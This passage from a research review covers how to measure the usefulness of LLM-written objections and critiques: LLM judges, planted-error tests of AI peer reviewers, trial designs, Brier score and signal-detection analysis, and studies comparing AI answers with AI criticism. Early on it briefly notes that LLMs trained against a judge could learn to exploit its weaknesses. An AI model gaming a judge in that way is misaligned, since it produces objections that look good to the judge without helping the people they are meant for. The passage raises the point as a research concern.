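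Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. In one test, using objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the LLM-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it rated none of them that high. Fluent, confident writing may have misled the untrained model. The dataset may also explain part of the difference, because its creators deliberately included some LLM-written objections that earlier LLM judges had overrated.

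The trained judge still outperformed the untrained model when the researchers reworded the objections, so it had not just memorised phrases. It may still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. This would matter more if developers used the judge to train other LLMs to write objections, because those LLMs could learn to exploit its weaknesses. The researchers expect such exploitation to be a major problem.

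### Scoring questions

An adviser can also raise a consideration as a question. If someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary because Dr Smith says so, a listener might ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care or whether other experts agree. Argumentation theorists call these critical questions and have drawn up standard lists of them for common types of argument.

For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions and almost 5,000 questions about them. The questions came partly from the standard lists and partly from an LLM. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61% of the questions useful, meaning the answer could weaken an argument in the passage. They labelled 23% unhelpful, meaning valid but unlikely to weaken any argument, and 16% invalid.

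To test an LLM, Calvo Figueras and Agerri have it write three questions about a passage and give it a third of a point for each useful one. In one passage, a speaker says that a form of capitalism "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses", so money in the developed world went elsewhere. Asking how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses" is useful. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, because the argument barely depends on that definition. Asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid, because the speaker never mentioned them.

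The annotators found the labels hard to apply consistently. Their agreement was 0.19 in a first trial and 0.26 in a second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.54 once they had to give a reason for every question they did not consider useful. Anyone who asks people to rate objections could adopt the same rule with little effort.

The best automatic method that Calvo Figueras and Agerri found compares each new question with those already labelled. If a labelled question asks for the same information, the method gives the new question the same label. Otherwise it gives no label. Original questions are therefore the hardest to score, as with model B, though adding more labelled questions should help.

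### Comparing the kinds of criticism

Other researchers classify criticisms without deciding whether they are right. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with reviews of the same papers by the open-weight model Gemma3-27B. They split each review into separate points and had an LLM classify them. For example, it labelled whether a weakness concerned a detail or the paper's ideas and significance, and whether a question suggested a revision. It also rated how fully the reviewer argued for each weakness on a scale from 1 (a bare claim) to 5 (an argument that dealt with counterarguments).

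For 600 of the papers, they also used a prompt that told the model to focus on what expert reviewers care about, such as whether the problem is important and whether the evidence supports the claims:

| | Human reviewers | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that concern ideas or significance | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Average depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
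| Questions that suggest a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The expert prompt changed how the model argued much more than what it criticised. The model's points looked far more thorough, but it closed less than half of the gap with human reviewers in how often it questioned a paper's ideas or significance. It also suggested fewer revisions. A scoring method that rewards fully argued criticism would therefore rate the expert prompt as a large improvement, even if the model had found no additional problems.

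The result for depth of argument needs some caution because Gemma also classified the criticisms. When a person checked 150 weaknesses, Gemma's labels for whether a criticism contained explicit reasoning agreed only weakly with theirs (0.31 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement). Another model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the person much better (0.73), and Yang and colleagues report that most of the main differences between Gemma and human reviewers remained when they switched models. Larger models may also produce different kinds of criticism. More importantly, nobody checked whether the criticisms were sound, so these profiles describe what a reviewer tends to raise, not how good the reviewer is. They could still help someone choose an LLM that raises different points from the people it is advising.

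### Planting errors

In some settings, researchers can create an answer key by planting errors in a document, then count how many a reviewer finds. This gives an estimate of recall, the share of all real errors that the reviewer detects, but does not measure precision, the share of the reviewer's objections that are sound.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) used this method to test the AI system that reviewed every paper in the main reviewing round of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. An LLM made 783 altered copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, inserting one error into each copy. The system then reviewed each copy, and another LLM decided whether the review identified that exact error. The study also surveyed the conference's authors and reviewers.

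The errors were of five kinds. "Story" errors affected the paper's problem or main contribution, "evaluations" errors affected its experiments and evidence, and "significance" errors affected how it compared with earlier work. The other two kinds affected presentation and technical correctness. The AAAI-26 system looked for each kind in turn, drafted a review, and then criticised and revised it. Biswas and colleagues compared it with the same model given a single prompt. They also had two people check 35 of the planted errors:

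| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system | Both people thought it worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The improvement over a single prompt is large and covers every kind of error. But the human check shows that a higher score is not always better for the reader. The two people agreed that 9 of the 35 errors were too minor to mention in a review, and disagreed about another four. A reviewer who sensibly ignored minor errors would lose points. Similarly, the stage that looked for significance errors found 53% of them, but only 45% reached the final review. This lowered the score, although leaving out minor points might have made the review more useful.

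A reviewer can also find more errors by objecting to more things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, found 71 but made 512 comments, or about seven for every planted error it found. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and made 227 comments, or about four for each. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked, so it is unclear which system would have wasted more of an author's time.

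Measuring precision takes more work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people check 316 possible mistakes that an AI system had flagged in 60 published papers, and separately planted 90 errors to measure recall. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counts false alarms on papers without planted errors. It covers only clear-cut errors, such as faulty calculations and citations that do not support a claim, and leaves out missing controls and the importance of the research, where an author might most want another opinion.

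Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, so combining different models helps a great deal. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One was a missing statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which a careful reviewer would have asked about. Someone who asks an LLM "what am I missing?" needs it to notice this kind of gap.

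### When a high score is not useful

Raters who use LMCA have to ignore what they already know, so they give an objection full credit even if it occurred to them while they were reading the text. This makes the ratings comparable, but an LLM could earn high scores for objections that every user has already considered. An objection's usefulness depends on the user as well as the text, so the same list of objections might help a new manager but waste an experienced one's time.

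Alternative framings score especially badly. LMCA's raters read each position literally, so if a text claims only that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another, the objection that it elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality. Suppose a manager writes that the most experienced of three candidates would be the best head of support. "You may need an engineer instead" would also get 0, because it doesn't dispute the ranking. It would probably also be invalid as a critical question, because it introduces something the manager hadn't mentioned, even though it could be the most valuable thing the manager hears.

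A list of objections also can't be scored by adding up the scores of its items. If two objections make the same point and both deserve 0.8, the manager gains almost nothing from reading the second. A better test would rate each objection by how much it adds to those above it.

Even so, a tool could use these scores to decide what to show. With a judge that ranks objections well, it could put the best one first, where the manager is least likely to skim past it. It could also leave out spurious concerns if the judge's ratings are accurate. Ratings would also make user trials easier to interpret. For example, if experts had rated the messages from the LLM devil's advocate that Chiang and colleagues tested, the researchers could have checked whether weak arguments explained its limited effect.

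## How can an objection's effect on reasoning be measured?

Expert ratings can show that an objection is sound, but not whether anyone reasons better after reading it. To measure that, researchers have to record what people think before and after they see the objection. They also have to estimate how many would have changed their minds anyway, since a second look at a problem can help even without new information.

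### Five arms

Suppose participants read a folder of facts about a company whose customer complaints have risen, and decide whether faulty billing software or slow replies are to blame. The researchers wrote the folder so that the right answer is the software. Participants record a first answer, which they cannot edit later, and their confidence in it. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of five arms, and afterwards everyone answers again.

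| Arm | What happens between the two answers |
|---|---|
| No help | Nothing |
| Reconsideration | A prompt to suppose that the first answer is wrong and think about why, for as long as people in the other arms spend reading |
| Sound objections | An LLM's sound objections to the first answer |
| Unsound objections | Unsound objections of the same length and fluency |
| AI answer | The cause that an LLM would choose, with its reasons |

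Someone who blames slow replies might read that nearly all complaints arrive just after bills go out, which is a sound objection. Someone who correctly blames the software might read that two regular customers say their bills are correct. This objection is also sound, though weak, and it could lead them to abandon the right answer. An unsound objection might be that the team replied faster this month, when the folder shows it replied more slowly.

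Comparing different pairs of arms isolates different effects:

- Reconsideration against no help gives the value of a deliberate second look.
- Sound objections against reconsideration gives what the content of the objections adds to a second look.
- Sound against unsound objections gives the importance of soundness.
- Unsound objections against reconsideration tests Nemeth's idea that even a wrong objection makes people think more widely.
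- Sound objections against the AI answer shows whether people do better with points to weigh or with a conclusion.

Earlier trials often lacked the arms they needed. The forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, for example, had no group that simply thought again.

The two sets of objections must differ only in soundness. The same LLM could write both, and people who have not read the folder could rate how convincing each objection sounds. If the unsound objections sound weaker, the comparison can't separate the effect of soundness from the effect of style. Experts could confirm which objections are sound by rating them on a scale like LMCA's.

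How well people do when shown the AI's answer depends heavily on how often that answer is right. If it is right in 95% of cases, people who copy it will do very well. Researchers therefore need many different cases, including some that the AI gets wrong, and should report the results for those separately.

Recording a first judgement is standard in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, people decided once before seeing the advice and once after. Without the first decision, researchers cannot tell whether a person learned something from the AI or already agreed with it.

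The two-step design may lead people to defend their first answer, whereas many people ask an LLM before they have made up their minds. Adding a group that sees the objections without giving a first answer would show how much answering first affects the results.

### Repairs and damage

A repair is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and damage is the reverse. The net effect of an intervention is:

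(repairs − damage with the intervention) − (repairs − damage with reconsideration alone)

Suppose each arm has 100 people, of whom 60 start with the right answer:

| Arm | Repairs (of 40 wrong) | Damage (of 60 right) | Change in right answers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 4 | 2 | +2 | |
| Sound objections | 10 | 3 | +7 | +5 |
| Unsound objections | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0 |

Two more people ended up right after unsound objections (third row), but the same was true after a prompt to think again, so the third row alone doesn't show that unsound objections help. The objections also changed ten minds to get that result, compared with six for the prompt.

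The net effect depends on how many people were right to begin with. In this example, sound objections repair 25% of wrong answers and damage 5% of right ones, while the prompt repairs 10% and damages about 3%. If these rates stay the same but 90 of the 100 people start right, sound objections repair 2.5 wrong answers and damage 4.5 right ones on average, and the prompt repairs 1 and damages 3. Both leave two fewer people right, so the net effect of the sound objections falls from +5 to 0. Unsound objections, at their earlier rates, would have a net effect of −2.5. A tool that helps beginners could therefore be useless to experts even if both groups respond to objections in the same way, which is a good reason to report repairs and damage separately as well as the total.

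With 100 people in each arm, a net effect of 5 could easily be due to chance. If each person judged one case, researchers would need about 580 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they recorded only final answers, they would need about 1,430 per arm, because much of the variation in final answers comes from who was right at the start.

### Better forecasts or just lower ones?

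Many judgements are probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a new hire will stay for a year. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the new hire stays for the year and 0.81 if they don't.

An objection can improve this score without containing any information. Suppose a manager gives every new hire a 0.9 chance of staying, but only 70% stay. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Now suppose an LLM responds to every forecast with "have you considered that this might go wrong?" and the manager lowers them all to 0.8. The expected score falls to 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64, or 0.22, even though the manager is no better at telling who will leave.

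What improved was calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell the hires who will stay from those who will leave. The Brier score combines the two, and a standard formula separates them. In this example, anyone who gives every hire the correct average chance of 0.7 scores 0.21. Poor calibration adds to that score, and good discrimination subtracts from it:

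| Forecasts after the objections | Added for poor calibration | Subtracted for discrimination | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 for everyone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for the other half | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the objections led the manager to doubt the people who were less likely to stay. Ninety percent of those with a forecast of 0.9 stay, and half of those with a forecast of 0.5 stay. Doubting everyone equally could not have brought the score below 0.21.

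General doubt can also make forecasts worse, as it would have for the underconfident intelligence analysts. If 90% of hires stay, lowering every forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 worsens the expected score from 0.09 to 0.10. A trial that tests objections only on overconfident people will make almost any objection look useful.

### Sharper eyesight or mere suspicion?

The same problem arises when people look for flaws, because someone who objects to everything will find them all. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, deals with this by counting false alarms as well as hits. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 arguments, half of them flawed, and marks those that seem wrong:

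| | Flawed arguments marked (of 50) | Sound arguments marked (of 50) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 30 | 10 | 1.09 |
| After general warnings | 40 | 20 | 1.09 |
| After specific objections | 40 | 10 | 1.68 |

Both kinds of help lead the reviewer to find ten more flaws. But the general warnings also lead the reviewer to reject ten more sound arguments, so they have only made the reviewer more suspicious. The last column shows how well the reviewer distinguishes flawed arguments from sound ones, using the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell them apart.

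Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate can mislead, though it seems simpler. A very trusting reviewer might mark 29% of flawed arguments and 5% of sound ones. That also gives a d′ of 1.09, but the difference is only 24 percentage points, compared with 40 for the reviewer in the first row. If general warnings moved the trusting reviewer to 60% and 20%, the difference would grow by 16 points with no gain in ability. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, warns that researchers make a similar mistake when they compare people's average ratings of true and false content. Higham recommends having people rate each item on a scale and calculating the area under the ROC curve. In this example, the area is the chance that the reviewer finds a random flawed argument more suspicious than a random sound one.

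Research on misinformation shows how much can depend on this choice. Psychologists have developed games and videos that teach people how fake news manipulates them, and early studies found that players believed fewer false headlines. When other researchers reanalysed five studies of two such games, they found that players had mostly become readier to call any headline false, including true ones. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 people, they found that participants got better at telling true from false and did not become more suspicious in general. The dispute is unresolved, and counting only the fake headlines that people caught would not have revealed it, because better discrimination and general suspicion both raise that count.

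A trial of AI advice found more right answers without better discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photos and its specifications, with an explanation for each.

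| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The extra information made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time, which is also what anyone who always agreed with it would have scored. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, their accuracy would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. With one that was right a quarter of the time, it would have fallen from 49.8% to 45.9%. A trial of AI objections could mislead in the same way if most of the first answers were wrong, because people who gave in to every objection would appear to reason better.

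### The second guess an AI has to beat

The reconsideration arm matters because people can sometimes improve their own judgements without outside help. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes an estimate, makes a second one assuming the first was wrong, and averages the two.

Averaging two estimates can help even when the second is worse than the first. Suppose a company will get 400 complaints next month and the manager guesses 500. The manager then looks for reasons why 500 might be wrong and guesses 250. The second guess is off by 150, but the average is 375, which is off by only 25. In general, if the first guess is too high by an amount e, the average is more accurate than the first guess whenever the second lies between 3e below the truth and e above it. Here that means anything between 100 and 500.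 The two guesses need to have different errors, preferably in opposite directions.

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then guessed again. The others followed a prompt based on an older technique called "consider the opposite". They had to assume that their first estimate was off, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for students who had just guessed again and by 4.1 points for those who had followed the prompt. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have improved accuracy by 7.1 points, so the prompt produced a little over half the gain of a second person's estimate. About a quarter of the students who used the prompt became less accurate.

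The prompt's advantage disappeared when White and Antonakis measured accuracy differently in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each date and taken each student's median. White and Antonakis noticed that students who simply guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those who followed the prompt. Each repeated guess counts as an improvement of zero. These zeros fall between the gains and the losses, and there were enough of them to make the median zero for 29 of the 51 students in the first group. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that both groups improved by 5.1 years, from about 131 years to about 126.

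Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the prompt's advantage depends on the measure, but argued that it was still real. Because the prompt gets people to change answers they would otherwise hesitate to change, Herzog and Hertwig saw no reason to prefer a measure that excludes this effect. Their recommendation to use several measures is sensible, but the size of an improvement matters more than how often people change their answers, and the prompt produced no additional improvement in typical error.

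Researchers have also disputed a variant of the method. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022), Van de Calseyde and Efendić had people make the second estimate from the point of view of someone they often disagree with. They reported more accurate averages in five experiments with 6,425 people. A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024), found that the benefit vanished once the analysis allowed the effect to vary from question to question. In three further experiments with 2,884 people, described in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), taking a disagreeing perspective helped on hard questions but did harm on easy ones, which may explain the conflict.

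The arithmetic of averaging fits this result. If the manager's first guess is 410 when the truth is 400, the second guess has to fall between 370 and 410 to improve the average. Someone who tries hard to disagree with a good guess will easily overshoot.

An AI's objections should therefore have to improve people's estimates more than either asking for a second guess or asking people to assume their first guess was wrong, with easy and hard questions tested separately. If researchers average the two estimates from people asked to assume they were wrong, they should do the same for people who read objections. Otherwise, the first group could do better only because its estimates were averaged.

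### Ratings, habits and time

Users' opinions of a tool are the easiest thing to measure, but they are often misleading. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers could not use LLMs, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. In a survey afterwards, reviewers who had used LLMs generally said the tools had saved them time and improved their reviews. But average scores for papers were almost identical under the two policies (3.31 and 3.32), and so were acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). Senior reviewers rated reviews written under the permissive policy only 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because those reviews were longer.

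Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have hidden some of the effect. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. If those rates also hold for the reviewers in the experiment, using an LLM would change rated quality by about 0.12 points instead of 0.08, which is still small. Neither policy allowed reviewers to ask an LLM for criticisms of a paper, so the experiment cannot show whether objections would have helped. It does show that users can report clear benefits when measured effects are close to zero. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that people's trust in an AI, or confidence in their own decisions, does not reveal whether they rely on the AI appropriately. Users' ratings of a tool are still worth collecting, because people will stop using a tool they dislike.

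Process measures record what people do between the two judgements, such as which facts they check or how many alternatives they consider. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), an LLM commented on more than 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the model Llama. After the LLM commented that the paper already seemed to include results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Revisions like this show that people read and used the comments.

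A process measure is most useful for explaining a result. If sound objections had no effect on the complaints task, researchers would want to know whether people ignored them or checked the folder and misread it. But a process measure cannot replace the result. In the trial of ACH with UK analysts, the technique made them much better at judging individual clues but no better at identifying the tribe.

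A tool could also change how people think when they are not using it. Someone who has read many good objections may learn to come up with them, or may stop trying because the LLM will do it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone new cases a few weeks later, without any help, and comparing the arms again. The new cases should need the same kind of reasoning but involve different facts, so that people cannot rely on remembered answers. People whose LLM gives answers might do better than the others on the first day but worse on this later test.

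The main drawback is the time objections take. Suppose each person spends six minutes reading and checking the sound objections, and the no-help arm shows no change. Then 100 people spend ten hours to get seven more right answers, or about 86 minutes per additional right answer. That is a short time for a decision about whom to hire but a long time for one about where to hold a meeting. The equal-time prompt is the right comparison for testing whether the content of objections matters, but a person deciding whether to use a tool also needs to know how it compares with stopping after the first answer.

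### When there is no answer key

The manager's real decision has no known correct answer, but experts could grade people's reasoning before and after the intervention, without knowing which version came first or which arm it came from. Thakkar and colleagues did this for 100 of the revised peer reviews, and graders preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen reviews that used most of the LLM's suggestions, so the figure does not show how much the average review improved. Reviewers who revised also added 80 words on average, and the researchers cite evidence that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly. Graders could compare versions of similar length, or check specific points such as whether the reviewer identified the paper's main weakness.

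Experts also need a way to assess points they had not thought of. If they use a fixed list of known problems, they will give no credit for new ones, but if they accept anything that sounds plausible, they will reward spurious concerns.

The other option is to measure how decisions turn out. Researchers could randomly give some managers objections to their choice of candidate and check a year later whether the new employee was doing well. No single case would show much, because nobody can see how the rejected candidates would have done, and good decisions sometimes turn out badly. The average over many managers would be informative, but if 70% of hires normally work out and objections raised this to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forecasting questions that resolve within a few weeks give faster results, and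 are a good compromise if they resemble the decisions people care about.

### A planned trial with student reviewers

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a trial that handles several of these problems well. The trial is a pilot with 50 students from one laboratory, each reviewing four of ten manuscripts about AI research. Students first write a review without help and lock it. Half of them then get a fixed set of AI comments on the manuscript, while the others spend the same amount of time reexamining it unaided. Everyone then submits a final review.

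The AI comments are much like objections. Each one contains a single concern, with its location in the manuscript, the evidence for it and how uncertain it is, but no recommendation to accept or reject. Before the trial, experts will check the AI's comments on a separate set of manuscripts. If a kind of comment proves unreliable, the researchers will withhold comments of that kind or have a person confirm them first.

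At least three experts will list each manuscript's major problems in advance. A separate panel, which does not know who had AI help, will decide whether any further concerns that students raise are real, mistaken or impossible to settle. The trial has three main outcomes:

- the share of the major problems that students find;
- the share of reviews with a serious but mistaken criticism;
- how often students drop or weaken a correct criticism from their first review without good reason.

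Yao and colleagues will count the trial as preliminary evidence of a benefit only if students find more major problems and neither of the other two outcomes worsens by more than a set margin. This test is stricter than the net effect, because additional repairs cannot make up for too much damage.

The trial has no results yet. When Yao and colleagues published the design, they had not obtained ethics approval or recruited anyone. They plan to preregister the trial, publicly specifying what outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them before they collect data, but statisticians and other experts still have to set the margins.

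The pilot is also too small to detect anything but large effects. With 25 students in each arm, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the share of problems found only if the AI comments raised that share by at least about 0.8 standard deviations. It could also easily miss harm. If mistaken criticisms appeared in 10% of reviews without AI comments and 20% with them, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference even if all 200 reviews were independent, and reviews by the same student or of the same manuscript are not independent.

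The trial has only two of the five arms, and the students who look again unaided are not asked to suppose they were wrong. If the AI comments help, it will remain unclear whether a good prompt would have helped as much, or whether students would have found as many problems after reading plausible but unsound comments. A larger version could add both arms. The researchers would have to tell students afterwards which comments were deliberately wrong, and keep those reviews from the manuscripts' authors.

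## Do people decide better with AI objections or with AI answers?

Several trials have compared people who get answers from an AI with people who get something closer to considerations, or no help. Most are small, and some tested simple statistical models instead of LLMs, but they give a first idea of what people gain and lose when a tool withholds its answer.

### Criticising a person's own reasons

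The closest to a direct comparison comes from Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 402 people judge whether each of 20 houses had sold for a low price (under $100,000), a high one (over $200,000) or something in between. People saw eight facts about each house, such as its age, living area and kitchen quality. One group worked alone throughout. For ten of the houses, the other groups had help from a statistical model that was right 80% of the time, in one of these forms:

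- a recommendation, with the model's prediction, its confidence and its reasons;
- evidence for and against each price category, without a prediction;
- criticism of the person's own reasons, also without a prediction.

Tian and colleagues call the last of these AI-Assisted Critical Thinking. The person makes a prediction and ticks the facts it rests on. Suppose they predict a high price because of the living area and the kitchen. The model calculates the probability of a high price from those two facts alone, averaging over the values that the other six might take. It then repeats the calculation with one more fact, such as the age of the house:

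change = P(high price, given area, kitchen and age) − P(high price, given area and kitchen)

If the house's age lowers the probability of the predicted price category by more than four percentage points, the person has overlooked evidence against their prediction. The system asks them to indicate on a slider how much the age would change their confidence. After they answer, it shows the model's figure and a figure from real sales of similar houses. The system also tests the facts that the person did use by removing them one at a time, and it presents the best case for a different price category. The person can revise their prediction after each stage.

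People who had recommendations were more accurate than people working alone, and so were people who had evidence for and against. The accuracy of the criticism group did not differ significantly from that of any other group. Criticism did reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, but it also led people away from right answers:

| | Recommendation | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
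| Agreed with the model when it was right | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

(People in the criticism group never saw the model's answer, so some of their agreement with its mistakes is probably coincidence. A house that misleads the model may mislead a person too.)

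Whether criticism leads to better decisions than a recommendation depends on how often the model is right. Criticism lowered agreement with the model by 7.9 percentage points when the model was right and by 12.7 points when it was wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, criticism would therefore lower accuracy by 0.8 × 7.9, or 6.3 points, and raise it by at most 0.2 × 12.7, or 2.5 points. If people reacted the same way to other models, criticism would do better only when the model was right less than about 62% of the time. The real threshold would be lower, because some people who avoided the model's wrong answer will have picked the other wrong category.

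Criticism also took longer, and most people did not enjoy it. Of 102 people in that group who compared it with getting a recommendation, 75 would have preferred the recommendation and 22 preferred the criticism. Some complained of too much information or said the criticism made them doubt themselves. Those who liked it said it left the decision to them and made them think.

The reduction in over-reliance appeared only among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. Tian and colleagues examined five such traits, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But they fit the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to use detailed criticism.

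### Evidence without a verdict

The evidence group in this trial used a version of Miller's evaluative AI. An earlier test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time, and could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The help again came from a simple statistical model:

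| | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The differences in time were clearer, with people using evaluative AI taking about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no AI or with only a recommendation. Reported workload hardly differed between the groups.

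The model's score of 0.178 was not much better than the 0.200 of people working alone, so no way of presenting its output could have helped much. Also, only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. When Kornowicz asked people how they had made their estimates, those with evaluative AI mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They may have examined the individuals less closely, or just had something else to write about.

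Le and colleagues had found that people decided more accurately with evaluative AI than with recommendations, without taking longer. Their participants also sorted houses into three price categories, so this result and the good result for evidence in Tian and colleagues' trial may be partly specific to house prices. Both trials also showed people the evidence without their having to ask for it.

Evidence might also work about as well as a recommendation because users can often work out the model's answer from it. SHAP, the method Kornowicz used to produce the evidence, splits a model's prediction into contributions from each fact, so users can compare the bars for and against. This may have happened in the house-price trial, where people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer 39.3% of the time when they saw only the evidence and 40.9% when they saw the recommendation. Evidence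 of this kind may therefore be closer to an answer than to a list of objections.

### Provocations and feedback on open-ended work

House prices and incomes have right answers, but people often want an AI's help with tasks that don't. *It makes you think* tested Sarkar's idea of AI as a provocateur with 24 people. Each person drew up a shortlist of either charities applying for grants or bad films for a family film night, in a 90-minute session that also included a tutorial, questionnaires and an interview. An LLM suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half of the participants also saw a short criticism of each suggestion. For example, the LLM might suggest favouring detailed proposals, then warn that detail doesn't guarantee success.

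The trial found no statistically significant effects on how varied the shortlists were, how often people voiced reflections, how reflective they said they were or how much they trusted the system. The shortlists were somewhat more varied with provocations. For charities, the typical similarity between two people's lists (where 1 means identical) was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without them. More variety would be welcome if LLMs were pushing everyone towards the same choices, but variety alone doesn't show that people decided better, because choosing at random would also produce varied lists.

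The interviews and think-aloud recordings are more favourable to provocations. They show some people questioning the suggested criteria and their own approach to the task. They also suggest that provocations work better when the task is important and not urgent, when the user feels responsible for the result, and when the criticism points to something the user can do. Each group had only 12 people, so these ideas need testing in a larger trial.

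Later work has not yet provided that trial. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) draws on small studies of two tools. One discusses paintings and might ask whether a viewer's interpretation would change if they knew the artist was working during a revolution. The other helps developers find privacy risks in AI products. The paper argues that provocations should be specific to the field, but it only speculates that these work better than general questions such as "why?", because neither study compared the two. Experts sometimes found the provocations condescending, while some novices treated the tools as authorities. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people given an AI's plan for a piece of work spotted more errors with prompts about the plan's assumptions than with "what if" questions.

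The provocations in the shortlisting trial were aimed at the AI's suggestions. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested feedback on the user's own plan. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio for a fictional cautious 40-year-old from 31 investment funds. Everyone used two versions of GPT-4o, in random order. One recommended which funds to buy and sell. For the other, people first wrote down what they intended to do and why, and the LLM added comments to their text about risks and gaps:

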